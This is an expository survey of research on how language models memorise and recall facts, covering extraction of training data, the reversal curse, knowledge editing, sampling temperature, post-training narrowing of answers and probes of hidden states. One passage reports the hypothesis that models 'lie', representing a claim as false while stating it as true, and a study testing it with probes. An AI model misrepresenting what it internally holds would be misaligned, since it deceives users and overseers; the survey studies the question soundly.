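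Larger models reproduced more passages, and all the models did better on passages that occurred more often. Longer prompts also helped. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These shares are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages.

Some passages, such as a run of consecutive numbers, are easy to complete without having seen them. The researchers therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that no claim of memorisation is valid without a matched comparison of this kind.

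A failed extraction is weaker evidence, because a different prompt might have worked. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi correctly when prompted with "3.14159", but 824 digits when the prompt also included the number e.

An extractable passage may also be unstable under sampling. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the whole passage every time, but random sampling does so in about 0.5% of attempts. A one-token answer straight after the prompt would still appear 90% of the time.

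Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, ask instead how much difference one document makes. For a document x, they define:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small models on random quarters of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. A news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. An article about stock options scored only 0.04, because the dataset contained many near-copies from which a model could learn the same template.

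Extraction measures whether a model can reproduce a passage, while counterfactual memorisation measures how much its ability to predict the text depends on having trained on a specific document. The quiz question about Tereshkova would probably be extractable but have a counterfactual score near zero, since removing one of the thousands of pages containing it would change very little. A birth date that appears in a single document could have a high counterfactual score. Neither measure shows whether the model can use the information outside the passage.

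### Models trained on invented biographies

To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, so that no model could have been trained on questions about them elsewhere. A six-sentence biography gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. One began with Anya Briar Forger's birth date, October 2, 1996, and later gave her employer, Meta Platforms.

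The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

When each person had one biography with the facts in a fixed order, the models learned the text almost perfectly. They predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the words before it, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed. More varied biographies made a large difference:

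| Biographies of each person in the training text | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One fixed text | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded texts, facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded texts, each in a random order | 96.6% |

So changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. Allen-Zhu and Li explain why using a probe that predicted each fact from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. With fixed biographies, the probe identified Anya's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it, not to Anya herself. With reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe was nearly always right by the end of her name.

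Birth dates fit this explanation. They always came straight after the name in the fixed biographies, and the models answered 33% of the questions about them, far more than for most other facts.

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters also produced nearly perfect answers to the questions used in the fine-tuning. Someone who asked only those questions would have had no reason to suspect that the model would fail on the other half of the people. A stable answer to a quiz question can mislead in the same way if the question was in the training text.

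### When rote learning becomes usable

Mixing questions into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that a small amount of later training can make memorised facts usable. They trained models to memorise invented facts as two names joined by a meaningless symbol. For example, "Gene Finley", the symbol and "Cody Ross" together meant that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. After this, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the right name for 36% of ordinary prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned it once on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using a single ordinary prompt. Accuracy on the remaining facts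 reached 76%. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved.

Repetition during memorisation can help a model acquire a fact it later uses. On facts about authors, a model that had gone through the memorised list three times before fine-tuning answered 35% of newly worded prompts correctly, while one that had gone through it 20 times answered 98%.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Wu and colleagues put the two names next to each other, whereas most facts in the fixed biographies came after several other facts. Their models had also already learned what "mother" means in ordinary pretraining, and only had to connect it to the symbol.

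### The reversal curse

A model that can recall a fact from many wordings may still recall it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the description before the name. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when new prompts gave the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when they gave the name.

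The model also failed on facts always stated with the name first. Given the description, it never produced the name, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so more samples would not have helped. A model can therefore score 96.7% on a demanding test of agreement under rewording and still fail completely when the question reverses the order of name and description.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 could reverse a fact when the prompt contained it, so the models don't lack the necessary logic.

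Later experiments replicated the result in newer models. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented celebrities. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero, but accuracy was nearly perfect when they put the whole dataset in the prompt instead. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, again found accuracy near zero with Gemma-3 4B after standard training.

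Berglund and colleagues suggest that a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" can fail to answer "Who is Bob's wife?" because training rewards it for predicting Bob after Alice, but not Alice after Bob. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer model in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. After training in one direction only, that model gives Alice the same score as every other wife when asked the reversed question, so each is an equally likely answer.

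The same paper shows that adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" makes h positive, although they contain no information about who is married to whom. They force the model to connect each name to itself, and the simplest weights that do this and fit the forward facts also connect Bob to Alice. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, adding such statements raised success on reversed questions from near zero to about 50%. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which a real model would do only approximately.

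A model that passes the reverse test may have stored a fact and its reverse separately, rather than as a single fact that works both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma to restore sentences with missing parts, which raised its accuracy on reversed celebrity facts to 45%. Accuracy was 0% when the missing part was never the name that the reversed question asked for. Even after successful training, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model had probably stored two separate entries, although a more complicated link could have escaped their probe.

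A model can sometimes use other facts to answer a question in a direction it wasn't trained on. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini did better than chance on reversed questions when the facts belonged to a larger structure. If a model has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, it can also use the second fact to infer that eagles are birds. Well-known facts also tend to appear in both orders in ordinary training text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that rare facts often don't, however large the training set. This fits the smaller gap between direct and reversed questions that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports for GPT-5.

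### Consequences and background facts

A second test is whether the model can infer something that follows from the fact. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", then checked whether it favoured "All troff are yomp". It did better than chance, but much worse than when the statements were in its prompt instead. Some of the successes may not have required deduction, because a model that associates "troff" with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp" may also associate "troff" with "yomp".

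In *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that answer a question correctly also get related background facts right. For a question about mountain peaks, one such fact might be that trees grow on mountains. They took these facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. They paired every true fact with a false one because some models answered "yes" to almost everything. A model's background score for a question was the average of its accuracy on the true facts and its accuracy on the false ones.

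They then used this score to predict whether the model would answer the main question correctly. In open models with up to 66 billion parameters, the score was only somewhat predictive. The researchers report that this "conceptual consistency" generally rose with model size, but they measured it with average precision, which makes the rise hard to interpret. An uninformative score would have an average precision about equal to the model's accuracy, so larger models could do better on this measure just by answering more questions correctly. AUROC would have avoided this problem.

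### Editing a fact

A third approach, knowledge editing, alters a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, then checks which other answers change. If the model uses the same fact to answer other questions, those answers should change too. Researchers measure the share of connected answers that change as they should and the share of other answers that the edit wrongly changes.

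Current editing methods do badly on both. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports average rates of about 63% for the first and 65% for the second on RippleEdits, a benchmark for ripple effects. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects and finds that only 19–26% of the logical consequences were correct.

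An edit may change the answer to one question without reaching the representation that other questions depend on, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the models had merely memorised most of the original facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an edit disturbs unrelated facts because their internal representations overlap with the edited fact's. Changes in answers that depend on the edited fact are therefore good evidence only if unrelated answers stay the same.

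Researchers could check how informative editing is by editing facts in models trained on invented biographies. Some models would be trained on reworded and shuffled versions of the biographies, and others on fixed texts. If the same editing method led to many more correct answers about an edit's consequences in the models trained on varied texts, the test would be measuring how the model had stored the fact. If the rates were similar, they would mostly reflect the editing method.

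### Four tests of one fact

The table applies all of these tests to the model that always answers "Valentina Tereshkova". It separates facts the model can use in only one direction from facts it can use in both, because the reversal experiments show that a model can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. For the edit, researchers would change the model's answer from Tereshkova to Sally Ride, an American astronaut.

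| Test | If the model has memorised only the quiz answer | If it can get from the description to the name | If it can use the fact in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse: What is Tereshkova known for? | A guess | A guess | Being the first woman in space |
| Consequence: Which country did the first woman in space come from? | A guess | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union |
| Background: Was Tereshkova a cosmonaut? Was she a ballet dancer? | No clear prediction | Usually right | Usually right |
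| Edit: Which country did the first woman in space come from, after the change to Sally Ride? | No systematic change | The United States | The United States |

The reverse question can't distinguish the first two cases, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model is only reciting. The consequence question can, but it also requires knowing that Tereshkova was Soviet. If the model gets that wrong when asked directly, its failure on the consequence question doesn't show whether it is reciting. Checking background facts is most useful for catching this problem. On its own, it is the weakest of the four tests, since a model could know a lot about Tereshkova from other texts and still be reciting the quiz answer.

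A correct consequence can also be a memorised sentence. Many texts presumably mention that the first woman in space was Soviet, so the model may repeat this without deriving it from her name. If its answer changes to the United States after the edit, but it still outputs that Tereshkova was Soviet, it probably derives the country from the name. If the answer stays the same, the model may have stored the country separately, or the edit may have been too narrow.

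### Facts that can only be memorised

One could object that these tests demand too much. A person couldn't work out from other facts about Anya Briar Forger that her birthday is October 2. People have to memorise such dates too, and we say they know a date if they reliably give it when asked. Wu and colleagues also note that learning facts inevitably requires some memorisation. On this view, knowing an arbitrary fact, at least in the lightweight sense of "know", requires only stable correct answers to fairly worded questions.

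Reversal may also be an unfair requirement. Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 people shared only 67,200 possible birth dates, so the question of who was born on a particular day would often have several right answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) similarly warns that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid question. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, although Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models.

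The objection is persuasive for arbitrary facts, but to know even these, a model must be able to recall them outside the sentences it learned them from. The models trained on fixed biographies could complete the sentence about a person's birth date almost perfectly, yet they answered only a third of direct questions about birth dates correctly. Few people would say that someone knows a date if they can give it only while reciting a whole paragraph. Once a model answers a range of direct questions correctly, further tests add little. For example, asking whether Anya was old enough to vote in 2016 would test the model's arithmetic as much as its memory.

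The distinction matters more for facts that people look up in either direction or use to draw conclusions. A model might list a drug's side effects correctly every time someone names the drug, but fail to suggest the drug when a patient describes the side effects. It might reliably state that a drug is a type of penicillin but fail to warn someone with a penicillin allergy. The distinction also matters for facts that change. After a developer updates a model to name a company's new chief executive, the model might still give the old one's nationality when asked where the company's chief executive comes from. Its consistent answers about who holds the job would then be a poor guide to its answers about that person.

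## How training and sampling settings change variability

A model's answers can become more consistent even when it has learned nothing new. The simplest way to bring this about is to lower the sampling temperature. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the formula. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

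p′ = p^(1/T) ÷ Σ q^(1/T)

The sum is over the probabilities q of all possible tokens. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. At temperature 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their total to get 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0.2, it raises the original probabilities to the fifth power, and the same division gives 0.88 and 0.12.

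| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Chance that ten samples all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 29% |

The model's parameters and stored information are the same in all three rows, but someone who saw only the samples might conclude that they came from three models with different degrees of knowledge.

Temperature also affects how many self-consistent errors researchers find. Tan and colleagues' test for these errors required 15 matching samples at temperature 0.5. If a model at temperature 1 gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, all 15 samples will give the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, this rises to about 40%.

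When answers are more than one token long, temperature can change which answer is most common, because the software applies it to each token separately. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthplace. It gives "Boston" a probability of 0.40 and "New" 0.60, then splits evenly between "York" and "Orleans" after "New". At temperature 1, Boston is the most common answer, with 40% of the samples against 30% for each of the others. At 0.2, New York and New Orleans get 44% each and Boston gets 12%. This is probably rare at ordinary settings, since Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common answer seldom changed between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

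Nucleus sampling, another common setting, limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. In the earlier example, where "Berlin" had a probability of 0.90 and "Bonn" 0.06, a threshold of 0.9 would leave only "Berlin", so the model would give that answer every time.

### Fewer different answers after post-training

Post-training can also make a model's answers more alike by changing its parameters. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, which Liu treats as a single meaning.

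Liu also used the first 200 questions to compare assistant models with the base models they came from. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, built on Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Tulu 3's rate was one question in 200, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. Two other assistants, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B Instruct, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. Liu suggests the difference depends on the training recipe, including the preference data, but these models also differ in size and family.

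*The Alignment Tax* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its percentages depend heavily on how answers are grouped. Liu grouped them mainly by how many pairs of adjacent letters they shared, which measures wording more than meaning. When Liu tested whether the Qwen assistant's answers entailed each other, as Kuhn and colleagues did, only 6–9% of the 200 questions had a single group. When the answers were compared using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, 79% of all 790 questions had a single group.

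Liu also cut answers off after 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the assistant's rate from 32% to 8%, while the base model's stayed near zero. Longer answers can vary more in wording, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the answers differed more in meaning. The results are evidence that the two versions of Qwen3-14B differ, but they don't show precisely by how much.

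In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar narrowing with different methods. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA, maths, programming and story writing, and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

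| Version of Olmo 3 | After training on example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

Liu concluded that preference training was the main cause of collapse, but the Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity before preference training and only another four points during it. The Think version's example answers came from only two other models, whereas the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore argue that the training data matters as well as the method. They also found that the variety of words stayed the same or grew while the variety of meanings fell, which Liu's letter-based grouping would partly miss.

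*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports the same direction of change for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Assistant models varied the location, characters and genre less than their base versions did. This is good evidence that post-training narrows output, but it shows little about facts because a story has no single right answer.

### Narrower answers and what the model can still do

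Answers can also become less varied because the wrong ones disappear. Karouzos and colleagues found that narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost diversity on a set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, post-training made Olmo much more consistently right on problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Under greedy decoding, the base model solved 56% of the problems and the Think version solved 93%. But when each model had 16 attempts, every version, including the base model, solved 94–97% at least once. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain many of these successes, because the answers are numbers and not choices between a few options. However, the experiment tested arithmetic, and nobody has shown that recalled facts follow the same pattern across these versions of Olmo.

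Post-training can also weaken abilities that the developer did not intend to change. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individual choice over the wishes of the group. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed that side. Fine-tuning them only to recognise the two sides restored much of the ability, either because the information had survived or because it was easy to relearn. Although the experiment tested values rather than facts, it is a reason not to assume that post-training changes only how often a model gives each answer.

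### Why preference training sharpens a distribution

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share r of raters prefers answer y to a single alternative, ideal training gives y a probability proportional to:

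(probability of y before this training) × r^(1/β)

This has the same form as the temperature formula, with the raters' preferences in place of the model's probabilities and β in place of T. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If the model starts evenly split between two answers and 80% of raters prefer one, a β of 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 99.9999%.

The same would happen with a factual question that raters can't answer. Suppose 60% of them prefer the wrong one of two dates for an obscure battle, perhaps because it sounds more familiar. After ideal training from an even split, the model would give that date about 98% of the time. Its consistency would reflect the guesses of a slight majority of raters. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, which could be one reason the effect differs so much between models.

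Slocum and colleagues propose a change that lets a developer control diversity separately from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is again evenly split between the two answers, then at one setting a model trained on the 80% preference would give the preferred answer 80% of the time. The same preference data could therefore produce either a nearly fixed answer or a varied one, depending on the setting the developer chooses.

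### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing models before and after post-training can't fully separate consistency from content, because the training changes both. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. When it is on, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Each model has the same parameters in both modes.

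Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from five sets, none of which tests simple recall. MATH-500, AIME and AMC cover mathematics. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro contains questions with up to ten options on academic and professional subjects.

Althoubi wanted to know how often a model's wrong answers to a problem match each other. If a model gives n wrong answers, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the collision index is:

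C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

C is the chance that two of a model's wrong answers to a problem, picked at random, are the same. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers, three of them "12" and two of them "15". There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pick one answer and then another. Both are "12" in six of these and "15" in two, so C is 8/20, or 0.4. C would be 1 if all five answers matched and 0 if they were all different.

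| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. These results are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because they come from only two models of the same family. Four of the increases were also individually too uncertain to rule out no change.

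Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so with reasoning on, the index covers fewer and probably harder problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, with a median increase of 0.12.

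Turning reasoning on or off doesn't change which facts a model has stored, so if it repeats a wrong answer more often with reasoning on, the extra repetition isn't evidence that the answer is stored more firmly. Althoubi suggests that the chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes the answer down. However, the setting doesn't isolate reasoning completely. The models' responses averaged about 6,300 tokens with reasoning on and about 1,400 with it off, which still leaves plenty of room to work through a question.

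Reasoning made the models' wrong answers match more often, but it also left fewer problems on which this could change a majority vote. If most of a model's eight answers to a problem are right, the vote will be right however the errors are distributed. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. These figures include problems with no right answers, which voting can't fix. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors left by a single answer, both for reasoning models and for the others Althoubi tested.

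Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict this result, as they found that the answers of Olmo 3's Think version did not become more diverse when they stopped it from reasoning. But they measured the distance between embeddings of all the answers, which may hardly change when one number replaces another in similar text. When they also checked the answers for logical contradictions, they found more disagreement on maths problems without reasoning. They attribute this to a greater variety of wrong answers, which fits the lower collision index in Qwen3. Olmo's developers also had not trained the Think version to answer without reasoning, whereas Qwen3 offers both modes.

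### Neurons that adjust the spread

Some neurons in a model also change how spread out its predictions are, with little effect on which token ranks first. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes on the way to the next hidden state. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

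Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation. Before the model multiplies its final hidden state by the output matrix W, it divides that state by its standard deviation, a measure of how large its numbers are. Entropy neurons add to the hidden state in directions that W maps close to zero, so the addition has very little direct effect on the tokens' scores. But it makes the hidden state larger, so the model divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

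The effect is similar to raising the temperature. Doubling the divisor halves the scores, just as a temperature of 2 would. Two answers with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 move to 0.55 and 0.45, so the first is still more likely.

To check this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average values and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated this with the divisor held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and sometimes most of it.

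One of these neurons affects how GPT-2 handles repetition in its prompt. When the researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice, it became much more confident the second time. Keeping the neuron at its level from the first pass made the output even less spread out, cutting its entropy by up to 70%. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence, which slightly worsens its correct predictions but makes its confident errors less severe.

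Token-frequency neurons adjust confidence by raising or lowering each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how often that token occurs in the training text. When Pythia 410M is uncertain, its output tends to move closer to the token frequencies in that text. The effect of these neurons is less separate from content than that of entropy neurons, because it favours some tokens over others. If two answers are nearly tied, a push towards common tokens could change which one ranks first.

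These experiments measured predictions of single tokens in ordinary text, not repeated answers to factual questions, and the effects varied between models. They show that a model can adjust the spread of its output without changing the ranking of its answers, but they don't show how much of the scatter in factual answers comes from this mechanism. The mechanism also doesn't seem to explain why post-training makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. Post-training could still change how strongly those neurons activate.

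### Comparisons within one model

Agreement is still useful when these settings are held constant. If a researcher asks one model many questions at the same temperature, in the same format and with reasoning either always on or always off, any difference in how stable the answers are must come from something about the questions or what the model has learned about them.

Althoubi's results support this reply. Within each mode, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92–0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81–0.89 on the other four sets combined. It worked slightly less well with reasoning on. Some of the success on the combined sets may come from mixing easy problems with hard ones, since the AUROC on GPQA-Diamond alone was 0.74–0.77.

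The settings have to leave some variation to measure. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.8 on another, with one rival answer in each case, a large sample at temperature 1 will show the difference. At temperature 0.2, both probabilities rise above 0.999, so ten samples will almost always match for both questions.

Even good settings don't make consistency a useful test of correctness if a model's errors are as stable as its right answers. On TruthfulQA, Liu found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50–0.55, depending on how the answers were grouped. The low score may be partly due to marking errors, since Liu graded the answers with a 3-billion-parameter model whose labels agreed only moderately with the reference answers. TruthfulQA's questions also target common misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time.

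Within one model, agreement among samples can help a developer decide which answers to check first. The developer can also use questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right when, say, nine out of ten samples match. The result applies only to that model, with those settings, on similar questions.

Comparing how often two models agree with themselves can't show which one knows more. The Qwen3-14B assistant repeated itself far more often than Mistral 7B Instruct in Liu's tests, but this could reflect its post-training rather than its knowledge. In a 2026 study by Ding, described by Althoubi, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the other models did on GPQA-Diamond, yet it was wrong on 48% of the questions where its agreement exceeded 80%. The exact figure is uncertain because students ran the tests separately and did not record which model versions they used.

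For the same reason, a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Althoubi fitted a formula that uses six signals, including agreement, to estimate the chance that an answer is right. A formula fitted to Gemma 3 models had an expected calibration error of 0.34 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.10 for one fitted to Olmo 3 itself. Formulas applied to a new model family mostly still ranked answers fairly well, but their probability estimates were unreliable.

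AUROC values aren't directly comparable across question formats either, because some right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c). Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions, which have four options, so K is about 18%, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. No signal from the model can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even the best signal could reach an AUROC of only 0.735. The model's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks less poor when the maximum is 0.735 instead of 1.

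A fair comparison of two models needs questions with known answers. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions consistently and gets 63 of those right, while model B answers 50 consistently and gets 45 right. Model A is consistent more often, but its consistent answers are right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for model B. Lowering model B's temperature would make its answers more consistent but would not add knowledge it lacks.

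## What probes of internal states detect

Sampling settings such as temperature don't change the hidden state that a model computes from a question. A probe that takes this state as input therefore avoids one of the main problems with counting repeated answers, which is that these settings affect how often answers repeat.

Models answer questions about famous people correctly more often, so a probe trained to detect correct answers might detect fame instead. Such a probe would look successful but provide little evidence of whether the model knows a particular fact.

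### Training a correctness probe

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained simple probes on two small open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They gave the model a question with a proposed answer, such as "Is Sting a police officer?" and "no", and took the final hidden state h from the last layer. They labelled each pair as correct or incorrect, then fitted weights w and a number b in the formula:

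p(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting the probe pushes its score towards 1 for correct question-answer pairs and towards 0 for incorrect ones, without changing the model's own parameters. To answer a new question, the researchers compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on all three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the difference was under one point on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 4.5 points on SciQ. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were no better than chance (50.4%), but the probe was right 71.0% of the time.

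The probe had learned from many labelled examples and GPT-J had seen none, so the probe's higher accuracy may not mean that GPT-J knew which claims were true and failed to say so. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. The researchers also used only one prompt format per experiment, and they expect that a better one would have changed the CREAK results substantially.

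### Where probes and answers disagree

Some researchers had taken gaps like these as signs that models "lie", meaning that they represent a claim as false but present it as true. If so, the probe should often be confidently right when the model's output is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this by dividing into thirds the probabilities that the probe and the output each gave to the right answer.

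Only CREAK had many cases in which the probe was in the top third and the model's answer in the bottom third, and it also had many probe errors. In the other sets, most disagreements occurred when the probe or the answer was uncertain. The probes were also better calibrated than the model's answers. When GPT-J gave a wrong answer a high probability, the probe often rated the right and wrong answers almost equally likely, and it was correct if it rated the right one even slightly higher.

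The probe and the answers also succeeded on partly different questions. A weighted average of their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% for the probe alone to 90.5%, so the answers contained information that the probe missed.

### Control tasks and new data

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe may find a pattern that fits its labels by chance. Researchers measure this risk with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on labels unrelated to the property of interest, such as random ones. If the probe does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is not evidence about the model.

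In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) ran a control of this kind on Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones. Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time retraining a probe on every layer and keeping the best result. Depending on the model, 5% of these runs reached an AUROC of 0.72–0.74 or higher. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be weak evidence in this experiment, although it is well above 0.5. The probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.99–1.00.

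A control task can't show which property a probe detects. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about famous people and 20 of 100 about obscure people. A probe that detected only fame would separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. It would also pass the control, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with fame as well as with correctness.

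Testing a probe on a new kind of question can rule out that it relies on patterns found only in the first kind. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which truth probes failed on new datasets or tasks. Probes for familiarity may transfer better than probes for truth. Brzezinka's familiarity probes still had an AUROC of 0.985–0.998 when trained on one group, such as athletes, and tested on another, such as writers or musicians.

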